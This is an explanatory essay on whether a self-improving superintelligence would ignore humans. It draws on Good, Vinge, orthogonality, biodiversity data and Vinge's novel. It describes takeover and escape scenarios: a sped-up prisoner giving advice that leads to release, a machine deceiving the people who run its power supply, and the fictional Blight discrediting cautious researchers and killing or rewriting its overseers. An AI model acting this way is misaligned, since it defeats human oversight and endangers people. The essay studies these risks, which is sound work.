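# Would a self-improving superintelligence ignore humans, and would that leave them unaffected?

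## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the possibility since the 1960s, and one popular guess is that such a system would ignore people as people ignore ants. A person walking to work is neither interested in the ants under the pavement nor hostile to them, and the ants get on with their lives. On this view, a machine as far above people as people are above ants would take just as little notice of people, who would carry on as before.

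That picture contains three separate claims. The no-interest claim is that a superintelligence would not care about humans, attend to them or deal with them. The no-harm claim is that it would leave them no worse off. The no-effect claim is that it would not much change the course or pace of human civilisation. Someone who compares humans to ants gives a reason for the no-interest claim but tends to assume the other two without argument.

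Yet each claim can be true while the other two are false. A machine with no interest in humans might cover the world's farmland with solar panels because it needs electricity, and people would starve. A machine that found people fascinating and spent its time curing their diseases would leave nobody worse off, but it would have taken an interest in them and changed history. The no-effect claim alone would hold if a machine studied one remote valley, ruined the lives of the people there with its experiments and did nothing else. It would have shown interest and done harm, but civilisation as a whole would have gone on much as before.

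Some people argue for the no-effect claim without comparing humans to ants. They think the pace of civilisation is limited by factories, clinical trials and legislatures rather than by discovery, so even a machine that made discoveries a thousand times faster would have to wait for them. This view is compatible with the machine being deeply interested in us.

### How a machine might pull so far ahead

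The expectation of a gap as wide as the one between people and ants rests on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any human and would design machines better than itself. Those machines would in turn design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

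A bootstrapped superintelligence is a machine that reaches superintelligence in this way, with each version building a better one. Good's argument is about what such a machine could do and, apart from the remark about docility, leaves open what the machine would want.

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up the argument and gave a reason to expect the process to be fast. He observed that animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a change only through survival and death. Humans can imagine the results of different actions, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did the same at much higher speed would be faster than humans by a similar margin, and since part of their work would be to create still more intelligent machines,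 each round could take less time than the one before. Vinge called the point at which this happens the Singularity, where "our old models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

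Vinge distinguished two ways of being cleverer than a human, and the difference matters for the comparison with ants. One, weak superhumanity, is a mind equivalent to a human one but running faster. To show that even this would be hard to contain, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. An hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who would wait nearly four months for a ten-second answer.

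Strong superhumanity is a difference in the kind of mind, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to describe precisely. He illustrated it with a dog's mind running at very high speed. A thousand years of a dog's life would probably not add up to one human insight, but the outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Good's loop includes this rewiring, since each version redesigns the next. The ant comparison also needs a difference in kind, because ants differ from humans in more than speed. A weakly superhuman machine would be to people roughly what a very quick person is to very slow ones. It might find conversation with them tedious, but it could follow everything they said and might share many of their concerns.

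Good's loop might not run away even if every version builds a better one. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, any number of them would add up to less than twice the first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the runaway on such grounds, arguing that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances and that nobody has given strong enough evidence that machine intelligence would keep growing at the speed required. The ant comparison, however, starts with a machine that is already far more intelligent than people, so one can grant the runaway and still ask what would follow.

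AI already does part of the work of building better AI. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026 at more than 80%, with people still choosing the goals. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it, though Claude itself produced these ratings. In November METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimates, as reported by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, were that Anthropic's models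 were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace implies something like a tenfold boost to researchers' labour, because labour is only one input to progress and each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. As Globaia notes in its summary of the METR findings, the gain still comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, and no system has designed and built its successor unaided.

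### What a superintelligence would want

How a bootstrapped machine used its abilities would depend on its goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else, as a commuter wants to catch the 8:15 train only to get to work. In this sense, an agent wants an outcome if it chooses actions because they tend to bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

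People who predict that a superintelligence would be indifferent to us mean, or ought to mean, that it would have no final goal that concerns humans, for good or ill. It might still have instrumental goals that concern them. A machine whose only final goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible would be indifferent to humans in this sense. But if people ran the power stations that supply it, it would have excellent reasons to watch them closely, and perhaps to bargain with them or deceive them. So indifference alone does not establish the no-interest claim.

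The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. On this view, even a mind able to master all of human ethics and history could have a final goal as empty as calculating digits of pi. Intelligence here means skill at finding the means to an end, and that skill does not determine the end. For example, a chess program searches through possible moves, scores each resulting position, and plays towards the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will use the same search to find ways to get checkmated. It will search just as many moves ahead, and nothing it computes about chess will change its goal back to winning.

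One doubt about the thesis is that a more intelligent machine might also reason better about morality, and so might come to care about people. Thorstad mentions this suggestion, crediting it to Eli Aleinikoff, but adds that the machine would need suitable moral motivation. Most of the disagreement is about this condition. A machine could work out correctly what it ought to do and have no tendency to do it, just as the altered chess program could hold a complete theory of how to win and use it to lose. Philosophers who think that sincerely judging an act to be right already involves some motivation to do it will find this less convincing, at least for a machine that can make such judgements sincerely.

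The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Engineers train AI systems towards particular behaviour, and the resulting goals may not be the ones intended, but there is no reason to expect them to be a random draw from all possible goals. If intelligence does not fix final goals, the gap in intelligence that the ant comparison relies on cannot by itself show that a machine would be indifferent to people, since a machine that was devoted to them or hated them could be just as intelligent. Anyone who predicts indifference also needs a premise about how the machine would get its goals.

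### The 1998 symposium

Early versions of most of the arguments for and against the ant comparison appear in a symposium that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. People had been discussing Vinge's Singularity for years, but Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to write comments, and 13 did. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited but did not take part. The participants included Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, Hanson himself, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Vinge replied to each of them. From 6 to 20 September the discussion moved to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological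 change, and was open to anyone.

In the replies, Vinge reduced the idea to two propositions: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Vinge conceded that the word "singularity" gave the impression that something would become infinite, but did not intend that meaning.

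The commentators most often criticized a stronger idea of Vinge's, that superhuman minds would be unknowable to us. If nobody can know anything about what such a mind would do, then nobody can know that it would ignore people, and the ant comparison fails along with every rival prediction. Hanson objected that a creature with a human level of understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if perhaps slowly. Vinge had no "killer argument" against this and was still drawn to the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, a superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It would coordinate vast amounts of information far below its awareness, while the part that made the decisions might be not much deeper than a human being.

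## What "indifferent" can mean, tested on how people treat animals

Any prediction of how a superhuman mind would treat people has to rely largely on comparison, and the comparison writers most often use is with how people treat animals. It can be comforting or alarming. Atkins (2012) gave a comforting version in *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You*, asking readers when they had last tried to have an intellectual conversation with an anthill, fought a gun battle with a colony of ants, or helped ants build a better mound. Atkins suggested that a machine might lose interest in people as the gap in intelligence widened, so that even a friendly or hostile one might "grow out of it". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) restates the idea with numbers, arguing that people would be "computationally irrelevant" beside a machine with a million times human problem-solving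 capacity, and that the machine might no more fight them than people fight ants.

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces answers to the public in which the physicist Stephen Hawking gave the alarming form of the comparison. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants, Hawking wrote, but if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". Hawking and Atkins describe the same human attitude but reach opposite conclusions, because Hawking's anthill is on land that somebody wants.

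### Four senses of the word

Calling a superintelligence indifferent can mean any of four things. In the strict sense, it means the machine has no final goal that concerns humans. It can also mean inattention, where the machine does not observe people or allow for them in its plans. A third meaning is that the machine has no dealings with people, in that it does not talk to them, trade with them, use them or experiment on them. The fourth is that the machine does not use or alter anything people need. Atkins asks three questions, about concern, attention and dealings, but does not ask whether the reader has ever needed the ground under the nest.

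Farmers who drain a marsh to plant wheat can be indifferent to the frogs in it, never look at one and have no dealings with any. The frogs die anyway, because they need the marsh wet and the wheat needs it dry. Indifference, inattention and a lack of dealings, even together, do not guarantee an absence of overlap. Of the four, only an absence of overlap would keep people safe from an indifferent machine, because the machine would then leave everything they need alone. That would not protect them from a machine that hated them, which could seek them out wherever they lived.

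Overlap has to include side effects. People who burn coal to heat their houses want nothing from coral reefs, but the carbon dioxide warms the sea. According to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*, about 84% of the world's reefs were exposed to enough heat to cause bleaching in an episode that began in 2023.

The comforting comparison relies on the case of an ant nest deep in a forest that nobody visits. People don't care about the nest for its own sake, don't know about it, don't interact with it and have no use for the land. The ants are safe, but only as long as nobody wants the forest, and they have no influence over that.

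People can be just as indifferent to an ant nest on a building site, but there the nest is in their way. In *Elon Musk Podcast*, Picciano quotes Musk, the head of the car company Tesla, on why an AI would not need to hate people to destroy them: "You don't hate ants. You're just building a road." Builders do sometimes stop for ants, though. *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (The Local, 2020) reports that Tesla had to relocate forest ants, reptiles and five bats when it cleared 92 hectares of forest for a factory, and that German newspapers expected workers to dig out the colonies with shovels and small diggers. *Protection even for the smallest*, by the railway company Deutsche Bahn, describes moving two nests of black-backed wood ants, which count as highly endangered in Germany, from a Berlin station in large paper bags. The nests were then surrounded with a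 ring of sugar so that the ants had food while they settled in. These nests survived because some people were not indifferent to them and had enough influence to make the builders act.

A gorilla whose forest is being cleared gets far more attention than any ant, and many people care about it for its own sake. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses gorillas to argue that a species can come to depend on the goodwill of a more intelligent one. A commentary on the book from the radio station WUNC (2014) describes the tension between gorilla poachers and conservationists. Concern from some humans does not guarantee the gorilla's survival when others want its body or its trees. The same could be true of people if there were several superintelligences, or one whose concern for humans had to compete with its other goals.

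Farmers take a close interest in their cows. They feed and house them, treat their illnesses, decide when they breed, and then slaughter them. This interest may be entirely instrumental, but it directly affects the cows because farmers want their milk and flesh. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), which proposes the relation between humans and animals as a model for the risks of superintelligence, lists domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption as the main ways people deal with animals. How an animal fares depends heavily on which of these it is subject to. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) points out that people treat farmed animals far worse than companion animals with very similar capabilities. So showing that a superintelligence would take an interest in humans would refute the claim that it would have none, but it would not show that humans would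 be any safer.

Vinge drew a similar lesson in 1993. He wrote that extinction might not be the scariest possibility and asked readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals". He thought some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible, but he expected superhuman minds to have plenty of uses for minds of roughly human ability, for example as components inside larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like humans, but so single-mindedly devoted to their task that people today would consider them mad.

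### How much of the harm is deliberate

These cases could be unrepresentative, but biologists have compared the causes of decline among wild species as a whole. In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) screened 45,162 studies and took data from 163 that compared at least two of five causes: changes in the use of land or sea, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive species. They left out studies of a single cause because biologists have studied some causes much more than others, which would have skewed a simple tally. They then split the studies into comparisons between pairs of causes and used the results to rank all five.

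Changes in the use of land and sea ranked first among the causes, mainly through the spread of cropland and pasture and their more intensive management. Direct exploitation, which is mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade, came second, but the difference was statistically significant only on land. In the oceans, exploitation came first and climate change second. The ranking does not give the share of losses due to each cause, and nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against it. The underlying studies cover vertebrates far more than insects.

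None of the five causes is killing for its own sake. A trawler's crew kills fish deliberately, but to sell them, and would be just as happy with a catch that involved no deaths. Exploitation therefore matches the case of the cow, which people deal with because they want something from it. Land-use change matches the case of the nest on the building site.

A more recent analysis puts even more weight on side effects. In *The global human impact on biodiversity*, Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025) compared 48,382 communities of organisms under human pressure with 49,401 communities at reference sites. Where they could count species, the sites under pressure had about 17% fewer on average, with a plausible range of 7% to 25%. Pollution and habitat change did the most damage, though pollution's high ranking is less certain because some of the experiments may have used unusually heavy doses. *Global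 land-use change rivals climate change in driving projected diversity shifts* projects that 68% of the land surface will have fewer vertebrate species by 2100, and attributes 48% of the total change to land use and 52% to climate.

A powerful species can also do harm through what it brings with it. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that past extinctions on islands were associated mainly with invasive species and overexploitation. The invaders included rats and cats that travelled on ships. Sailors who had no use for an island's birds or their nesting grounds could still leave behind animals that ate the birds' eggs.

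### Which ignored species do well

Ants seem to be good evidence for the comforting view, because people mostly ignore them and they are very numerous. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) gives the first detailed worldwide estimate based on field counts, using 489 studies. It multiplies the density of ants in the leaf litter of each major habitat type by that habitat's area, then adds estimates for ants in trees and ants that stay in the nest. The total is about 20 quadrillion ants, give or take 5 quadrillion, or roughly 2.5 million per person. They contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as humanity. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg et al., 2023) puts the dry mass of all land arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders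 and mites, at around 300 million tonnes, similar to that of people and their livestock.

These totals are for one period, so they cannot show whether ant numbers are rising or falling. Earlier estimates were lower, but they were based on the assumption that ants make up about 1% of the world's insects, so the higher figure does not mean that ants have multiplied. Comparing habitats is more informative. Pitfall traps, which catch walking ants, caught about one-sixth as many in urban green spaces as in savannas. Leaf litter in forests, including plantations, held four times as many ants as leaf litter in shrubland. Ants can evidently live on land that people use, provided it still has what they need.

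The total also hides what happens to particular kinds of ant. Scientists have named more than 15,700 ant species and subspecies, but humans are a single species, so the closer comparison is with how one ant species fares when people arrive. Liu and colleagues studied this in Fiji for *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025), using genetic variation within living populations to reconstruct how their sizes had changed over time. Of the species found only in Fiji, 79% were in decline. The declines began after people reached the islands about 3,000 years ago and accelerated in the past 300, while ants that had arrived recently were expanding. The species most sensitive to habitat disturbance were the most likely to be declining. The team could not determine the exact cause, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities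 in Sharp Decline*, though the clues point to human activity. The early settlers presumably had no more interest in one kind of ant than in another, but the species differed in whether they could live with the changes people made.

Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern among 31,865 species of land vertebrates, of which 7,569 live only on islands. Of the island species, 3.1% have died out since 1500 and another 34% are now threatened, compared with 0.3% and 19.3% of the others. A small range and a narrow choice of habitats were the most reliable predictors of risk among the island species. Conservationists classify some species as threatened because their ranges are small, which could make the link between range and risk circular, but the link held when Zhang and colleagues left those species out.

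Body size is a less reliable guide. Larger species were at higher risk among the island birds and mammals, and Keck and colleagues found the greatest local losses among the largest organisms. *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* also links large bodies, small ranges and specialised habits to extinctions in the distant past. But *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* reports that heavier species were at lower risk once other traits were taken into account, and that species with larger brains were at higher risk.

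By these measures humans are in a strong position. They live on every continent, including in deserts and the Arctic, and eat almost anything. A wide range protects a species because people usually damage one place at a time, leaving survivors elsewhere. But if a machine altered the atmosphere or temperature of the whole planet, it would affect every human population at once. People also need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow band of temperatures, even though clothing, buildings and trade let them live far from where those are plentiful. Their prospects beside an indifferent superintelligence would depend on how much it used or changed these resources and conditions.

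### Where the comparison fails

All of these comparisons start with a species that already has enormous power over the others. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the essayist Mike Brock objects that this is what the comparison was supposed to prove. He argues that the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness but doesn't show which abilities would make people helpless. It would also have to explain what the machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who might oppose it. Similarly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), regard AI as a normal technology like electricity and say that both utopian and dystopian visions tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species". Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that human control over other species has limits, and that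 intelligence may not be the best explanation for it.

Brock is right that the fate of gorillas cannot show that a machine would gain power. But the objection counts just as much against the comforting comparison of people to ants, which assumes that the machine already has such power over people. To take people's farmland, a superintelligence would need control of machinery, money or people willing to act for it, as well as its intellect. If it never got any of these, the no-harm claim might well be true, but because of the machine's weakness rather than its indifference.

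Ants also had no part in designing human minds. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which did not intentionally steer human evolution, whereas people build AI systems and can try, perhaps without success, to shape their goals. A different comparison may therefore fit better. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) considers the relations between parents and children, humans and aliens, and ordinary and biologically enhanced people, as well as the one between humans and animals. If ants had somehow arranged for humans to love them as many people love dogs, builders would plan roads around anthills, because people would not be indifferent to ants. People may be able to design a machine's goals, which is a reason to doubt that it would be indifferent to them, but this would not protect them if it were.

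A biologist raised another difference with Hawking, arguing that species compete for resources because billions of years of natural selection favoured those that reproduced most, while a designed machine need not have that drive. Hawking agreed that a machine could have any goals, but replied that survival and more resources would help it with almost any of them.

Ants in the path of a new road cannot ask the builders to move it, take them to court or disable the bulldozer. Humans can talk, organise in large numbers and build machines of their own, and they might notice a dangerous project early enough to stop it. Unlike ants, they might also have something to offer in exchange. Carlsmith counters that artificial agents could also form groups and develop technology, perhaps more effectively. Human abilities would help most while the machine still depended on people or could not yet defend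 itself.

Ants and other insects are not entirely helpless either. In *Singularity*, part of the Extropians list discussion, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) questioned whether people would be as unable to understand superhuman minds as insects are to understand people. Finney wrote that insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts contain a working model of the world, including humans. A butterfly flies away from large animals, which is often the right response to a human. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long lived closely with people, often to people's detriment. Finney inferred that humans might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts.

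This is a persuasive answer to the claim that nothing can be known, but it gives less reassurance about safety. Finney's examples are insects that did well, whereas most of Fiji's native ant species did not. A butterfly's instinct to flee an approaching body also does not help when someone ploughs up the meadow where its caterpillars feed. People could learn much faster than natural selection adapts insects, but predicting that a dam will flood their valley only helps those who can stop it or have somewhere else to go.

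Finally, people have practical reasons to keep other species alive, even ones they don't care about. Ants spread seeds and, according to Schultheiss and colleagues, can turn over up to 13 tonnes of soil per hectare a year and raise the nutrients available nearby tenfold. A farmer who has never thought about ants still benefits from them, and a society that destroyed too many of the creatures it ignored would eventually run short of food. A machine that did not eat or breathe would lack this reason for restraint. It would also need no crops or pasture, so it might leave alone much of the land that people take from other animals.

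## The Powers in Vernor Vinge's fiction and what the story has to assume

In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds mostly ignore humans and the humans mostly survive, but the two live in different parts of the galaxy, whereas ants and humans share the same land. Vinge separated them because he expected superhuman machines within decades, which left him little future in which to set stories about people in starships. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that interstellar empires now seemed likely to come after the human era, while he and his readers were not post-human. He therefore divided the galaxy into Zones with different physical laws, which he called a gimmick that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". In his replies to the 1998 symposium, he wrote that the Zones were meant to give him "a playing field where I can actually play with the different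 possibilities". *A Finite Future* (2011), whose author thinks the Singularity "completely kooky", traces Vinge's search for ways round it back to an earlier novel, *Marooned in Realtime*.

### The Zones and the Powers

The Unthinking Depths are at the centre of the galaxy, and hardly any intelligence can exist there. The Slow Zone surrounds them and includes Earth. Human brains work normally there, but nothing travels faster than light and nobody can build a truly intelligent machine. Vinge used the Slow Zone to explore a future in which technical progress levels off after a few hundred years and people remember the present as the "era of failed dreams". Farther out is the Beyond, with faster-than-light ships and nearly sentient machines. The outermost region, the Transcend, begins roughly 40,000 light-years from the centre. Minds can become superhuman only in the Transcend, and those that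 do are called Powers.

The limits apply to anyone who crosses a boundary. In Chapter 7, Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone, describes an expedition of twenty ships that headed towards the centre in search of older civilisations. The ships lost contact one after another as computers failed or crews made gross mistakes. Pham, who has since been revived, guesses that by the end his own crew was "staggering around at about IQ 60", and that he probably killed them all by fooling with the life support. The critic John Clute (2020) points out in his *Introduction* to the novel that Poul Anderson used a similar idea in *Brain Wave* (1954), where the solar system leaves a region of space that had been dulling everyone's mind.

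In Chapter 8, Ravna Bergsndot, a human who works at a communications hub called Relay, tells Pham that people are dumb animals to the Powers. She says everything people do to animals, from charity to genocide, has "a million elaborations in the Transcend". She compares the Beyond to the depths of an ocean, where the beings at the surface can't effectively reach the creatures below, although they sometimes fish for them or poison the upper levels. She thinks that without the Zones, "human-equivalent intelligence would probably not exist".

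So even in the novel, the Powers' lack of interest is not people's main protection. Some Powers are malevolent and some playful, but nearly all have better things to do than "exterminating cockroaches in the wild". Some of what they make also comes down to the Beyond, where devices that nobody there can manufacture, such as antigravity fabric, are the greatest physical wealth.

Few Powers stay in communication for more than five or ten years. People in the Beyond have countless explanations for this silence, thousands of them supposedly from the Powers themselves. Ravna favours a simple one, similar to Vinge's 1993 argument for expecting a fast Singularity. She reasons that a species with human intelligence can reach the limits of its Zone within a few thousand years. In the Transcend, change can be so rapid that a new Power destroys its creators, so she is not surprised that the Powers don't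 last either.

This is only her guess. People in the Beyond cannot tell a dead Power from one that has lost interest in talking. Vinge left the matter open in his notes too. He explains in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that about a quarter of his manuscript consisted of hidden comments by him and his consultants, which a later edition made public. One consultant asks whether the Powers really are short-lived or turn into something less and less comprehensible or physical. In another note, Vinge suggests that the Powers only seem capricious, because people see so little of them.

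### Old One and the Blight

Two Powers drive the plot by taking an interest in the Beyond. Staff at Relay jokingly call one of them Old One because they have known it for eleven years. It wants information about a disaster in Straumli Realm, a human civilisation, pays well for it, and has no quarrel with Relay. Yet within about three weeks it uses almost 5% of Relay's capacity and accounts for 90% of remote visits to the archive. Ravna's employer calculates that meeting all of Old One's requests would leave Relay useless to its other customers, on whom Relay will depend once Old One has gone. Old One also wants to buy Pham, and Ravna fears that it would break him up into millions of simulations of human nature.

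The Blight causes the disaster. Researchers from Straumli Realm found a lost archive in the Transcend and followed instructions in it that promised great wealth. Civilisations take such risks because the side with better computers wins almost any economic or military contest, and the best computers work only at the top of the Beyond and above. The instructions are hard to test safely, because they can be tested properly only in the Transcend, where they become sentient when run.

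Ravna reconstructs what probably happened from similar cases. The early programs were more effective than anything in the Beyond and seemed well behaved. Then some leaked onto the laboratory's network and distorted the information on it. They made the most cautious researchers look incompetent and invented emergencies, and the staff responded by building more sophisticated devices with fewer safeguards. By the time the Blight became superhuman, it may already have killed or rewritten the people meant to watch it. It went on to take over the civilisation that had sent the researchers, where a trader recalls officials behaving as if they were somebody's "fingers".

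Old One does not take the Blight seriously. In Chapter 16 it explains that Powers normally gain a great deal from cooperation, and that the Blight had seemed too pitiful ever to kill another Power. Observers in the Beyond have also relaxed, because the Blight's expansion has slowed, which fits the conventional view that its interests have natural limits. The Blight then kills Old One and destroys Relay.

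Relay is far below the Transcend, so the Blight cannot think at full strength there, but its attack does not require that. Over several weeks it has slipped in a few grams of self-replicating material, which is now destroying Relay's best machines. Limiting how intelligent minds can be in a region gives little protection against a weapon that a more intelligent mind designed elsewhere.

In Chapter 41, the heroes stop the Blight with Countermeasure, a device that briefly darkens a sun to power itself and moves the boundary of the Slow Zone far outwards. The Slow Zone engulfs the Blight along with a huge number of civilisations whose ships and machines cannot work there. Ravna expects a million of them to die, though nobody wanted them dead. The device has no conscious thoughts, and its makers, who are apparently beyond even the Powers, never explain themselves. The Zones themselves may be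 artificial. In 1998 Vinge gave them as an example of a superhuman creation that people might mistake for a force of nature.

### Removing the assumptions one at a time

Three things keep most Powers from troubling people. Physics keeps them out of the regions where people live, they think so fast that they soon burn out or move on, and they gain little by expanding. Removing one at a time gives an idea of how much each protects people.

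Without the physical barrier of the Zones, a Power would appear wherever somebody built one. The Straumli researchers, who had to work more than a hundred light-years from home, could have built the Blight in a city. The Powers' short lives would give people little protection. At the millionfold speed of the prisoner in Vinge's 1993 essay, a Power would do ten million years of thinking in ten years, and people could build another when it burned out. The Powers would also have more to gain from expanding, since a planet in the Slow Zone is of little use to them mainly because they cannot think there.

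If the barrier remained but the Powers lived indefinitely, they would accumulate, because species have been moving into the Transcend for billions of years. Some Powers would have time for projects in the Beyond that took millennia. The Blight's fleet is thirty light-years from its target when the Slow Zone engulfs it, and it then needs about a thousand years to get there. A Power that expected to last a decade would have no reason to send ships on such a voyage, but one that could wait a thousand years might.

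Ravna's explanation for the short lives, that greater intelligence brings faster change, is also doubtful as a prediction about real machines. A mind can change its methods without changing its goals, as the altered chess program would if it searched more moves ahead. A machine whose final goal concerned the distant future would have a reason to make sure that it or a successor kept working towards that goal.

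In the novel, the Blight is a Power that does gain from expanding. The Zones still exist and most other Powers still have better things to do, but neither fact helps the people whose governments the Blight has taken over. When there are many superhuman minds, people need every one that can reach them to leave them alone, not just most.

In a universe without Zones, a machine could think on Earth as well as anywhere else, and Earth's metals and sunlight might be useful to it. Anyone who expected it to behave like a typical Power would need another reason to think it would soon fall silent or have no use for more resources. Vinge did not expect Zones to prevent superhuman intelligence in the real world. When the science fiction convention Norwescon asked him in 2009 whether it was still on schedule to arrive by 2030, he said the world was "on track".

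Yudkowsky argued in a mailing-list message, *Re: Zones of Thought* (1996), that even real Zones would not stop a genuine Power, and that it would know enough physics to rewrite them whenever it liked. He added that such a Power would not be surprised by the Blight or gone after ten years. He found the Zones less unrealistic than the Powers' ignorance, since the universe surely contains things that people don't know about. His argument about physics goes too far as a general claim, because understanding a physical limit doesn't always provide a way round it. Someone who knew why nothing travels faster than light might still be unable to exceed that speed. But in the novel somebody built a device that moves the Zones, so it is fair to ask why no Power had worked out how to move them.

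### Yudkowsky's list of barriers

Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a response to the symposium, listed sixteen "Zone Barriers", or reasons superintelligences might not interact with humanity, might do so only to a limited extent, or might preserve the world as it is. He took many of them from science fiction and rated how plausible each was.

| Barrier | What would have to be true | Rating in 1998 |
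|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Our universe is inhospitable to superintelligences and easy to leave, so they go | Moderate |
| Life is meaningless | A superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value, and stops acting | Moderate |
| The Mortal/Singularity Compact | Superintelligences reserve a tiny share of their capacity for the species that created them | Low |
| The Archive | People become superintelligent but keep their earlier selves running | Low |
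| The simulation | Our world is a simulation, and its operators may not permit superintelligence | Slight |
| The Embrace of Tides | Advanced minds prefer to live near neutron stars and black holes | Slight |
| Bottlenecks | Progress stalls somewhere on the way to superintelligence | Slight |
| Synchronization | All of humanity becomes more intelligent together, at the same slow pace | Very slight |
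| The Pause | Whoever first masters nanotechnology confiscates most advanced technology for a thousand years | Very slight |
| Lost souls | Superintelligences use people for spare atoms, but people have immortal souls | Very slight |
| Conflicts between Powers | Rival superintelligences block one another's plans for Earth | Very slight |
| Weird motivations | Superintelligences can have arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans gave them | Very slight |
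| The best of all worlds | God or a superintelligence made our world as a continuing fulfilment of the ultimate good | Not plausible |
| Zones of Thought | Superhuman thought is possible only at the edges of the galaxy | Not plausible |
| Basic upper limit | Minds far beyond the human level cannot exist | Not plausible |
| In silence and quiet | Superintelligences are too wise to interfere in the lives of others | Not plausible |

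Very few of these describe a superintelligence that stays on Earth and ignores people. Several prevent or delay its existence. Each of the rival Powers cares very much what happens to Earth, but their efforts cancel out. Yudkowsky imagined them preventing both geniuses and nuclear wars, so that technology advanced slowly. It would then be roughly true that the Powers had no effect on humans, but completely false that they had no interest in them.

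Yudkowsky came closest to the ant comparison in a variation he discussed under "In silence and quiet". Superintelligences might remain on Earth but think with some resource that never runs out. If they did not care about humans, they would ignore them, and the result would be much the same as if they had left. This depends on the unlimited resource at least as much as on the indifference. Later in the same document, Yudkowsky asked whether superintelligences would still need atoms and whether they would value humans. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he concluded, "we're dead". If they neither needed atoms nor valued humans, people might be left alone, or even receive all the computing capacity they wanted. He said he had no idea which answers were right.

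The ratings are Yudkowsky's guesses, and he presented them that way. He gave leakage a moderate rating without identifying any physics that would let a machine leave the universe. Even if there were a way out, a machine would have to find it before it did much damage, and people would have to stop building machines that stayed.

Yudkowsky gave weird motivations a low rating because he thought then that moral questions had true answers and that arbitrary goals, lacking a deeper justification, would fade as a mind improved. He gave an 85% chance that, at least for AI systems humans could design, there was a level of intelligence beyond which rational goals were certain to prevail. The orthogonality thesis contradicts this, and Yudkowsky has since accepted the thesis and argues that it makes superintelligence extremely dangerous. This change also weakens one of the two barriers he considered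 most plausible. If a machine kept its goals whatever it learned about morality, concluding that they had no value would not make it stop acting.

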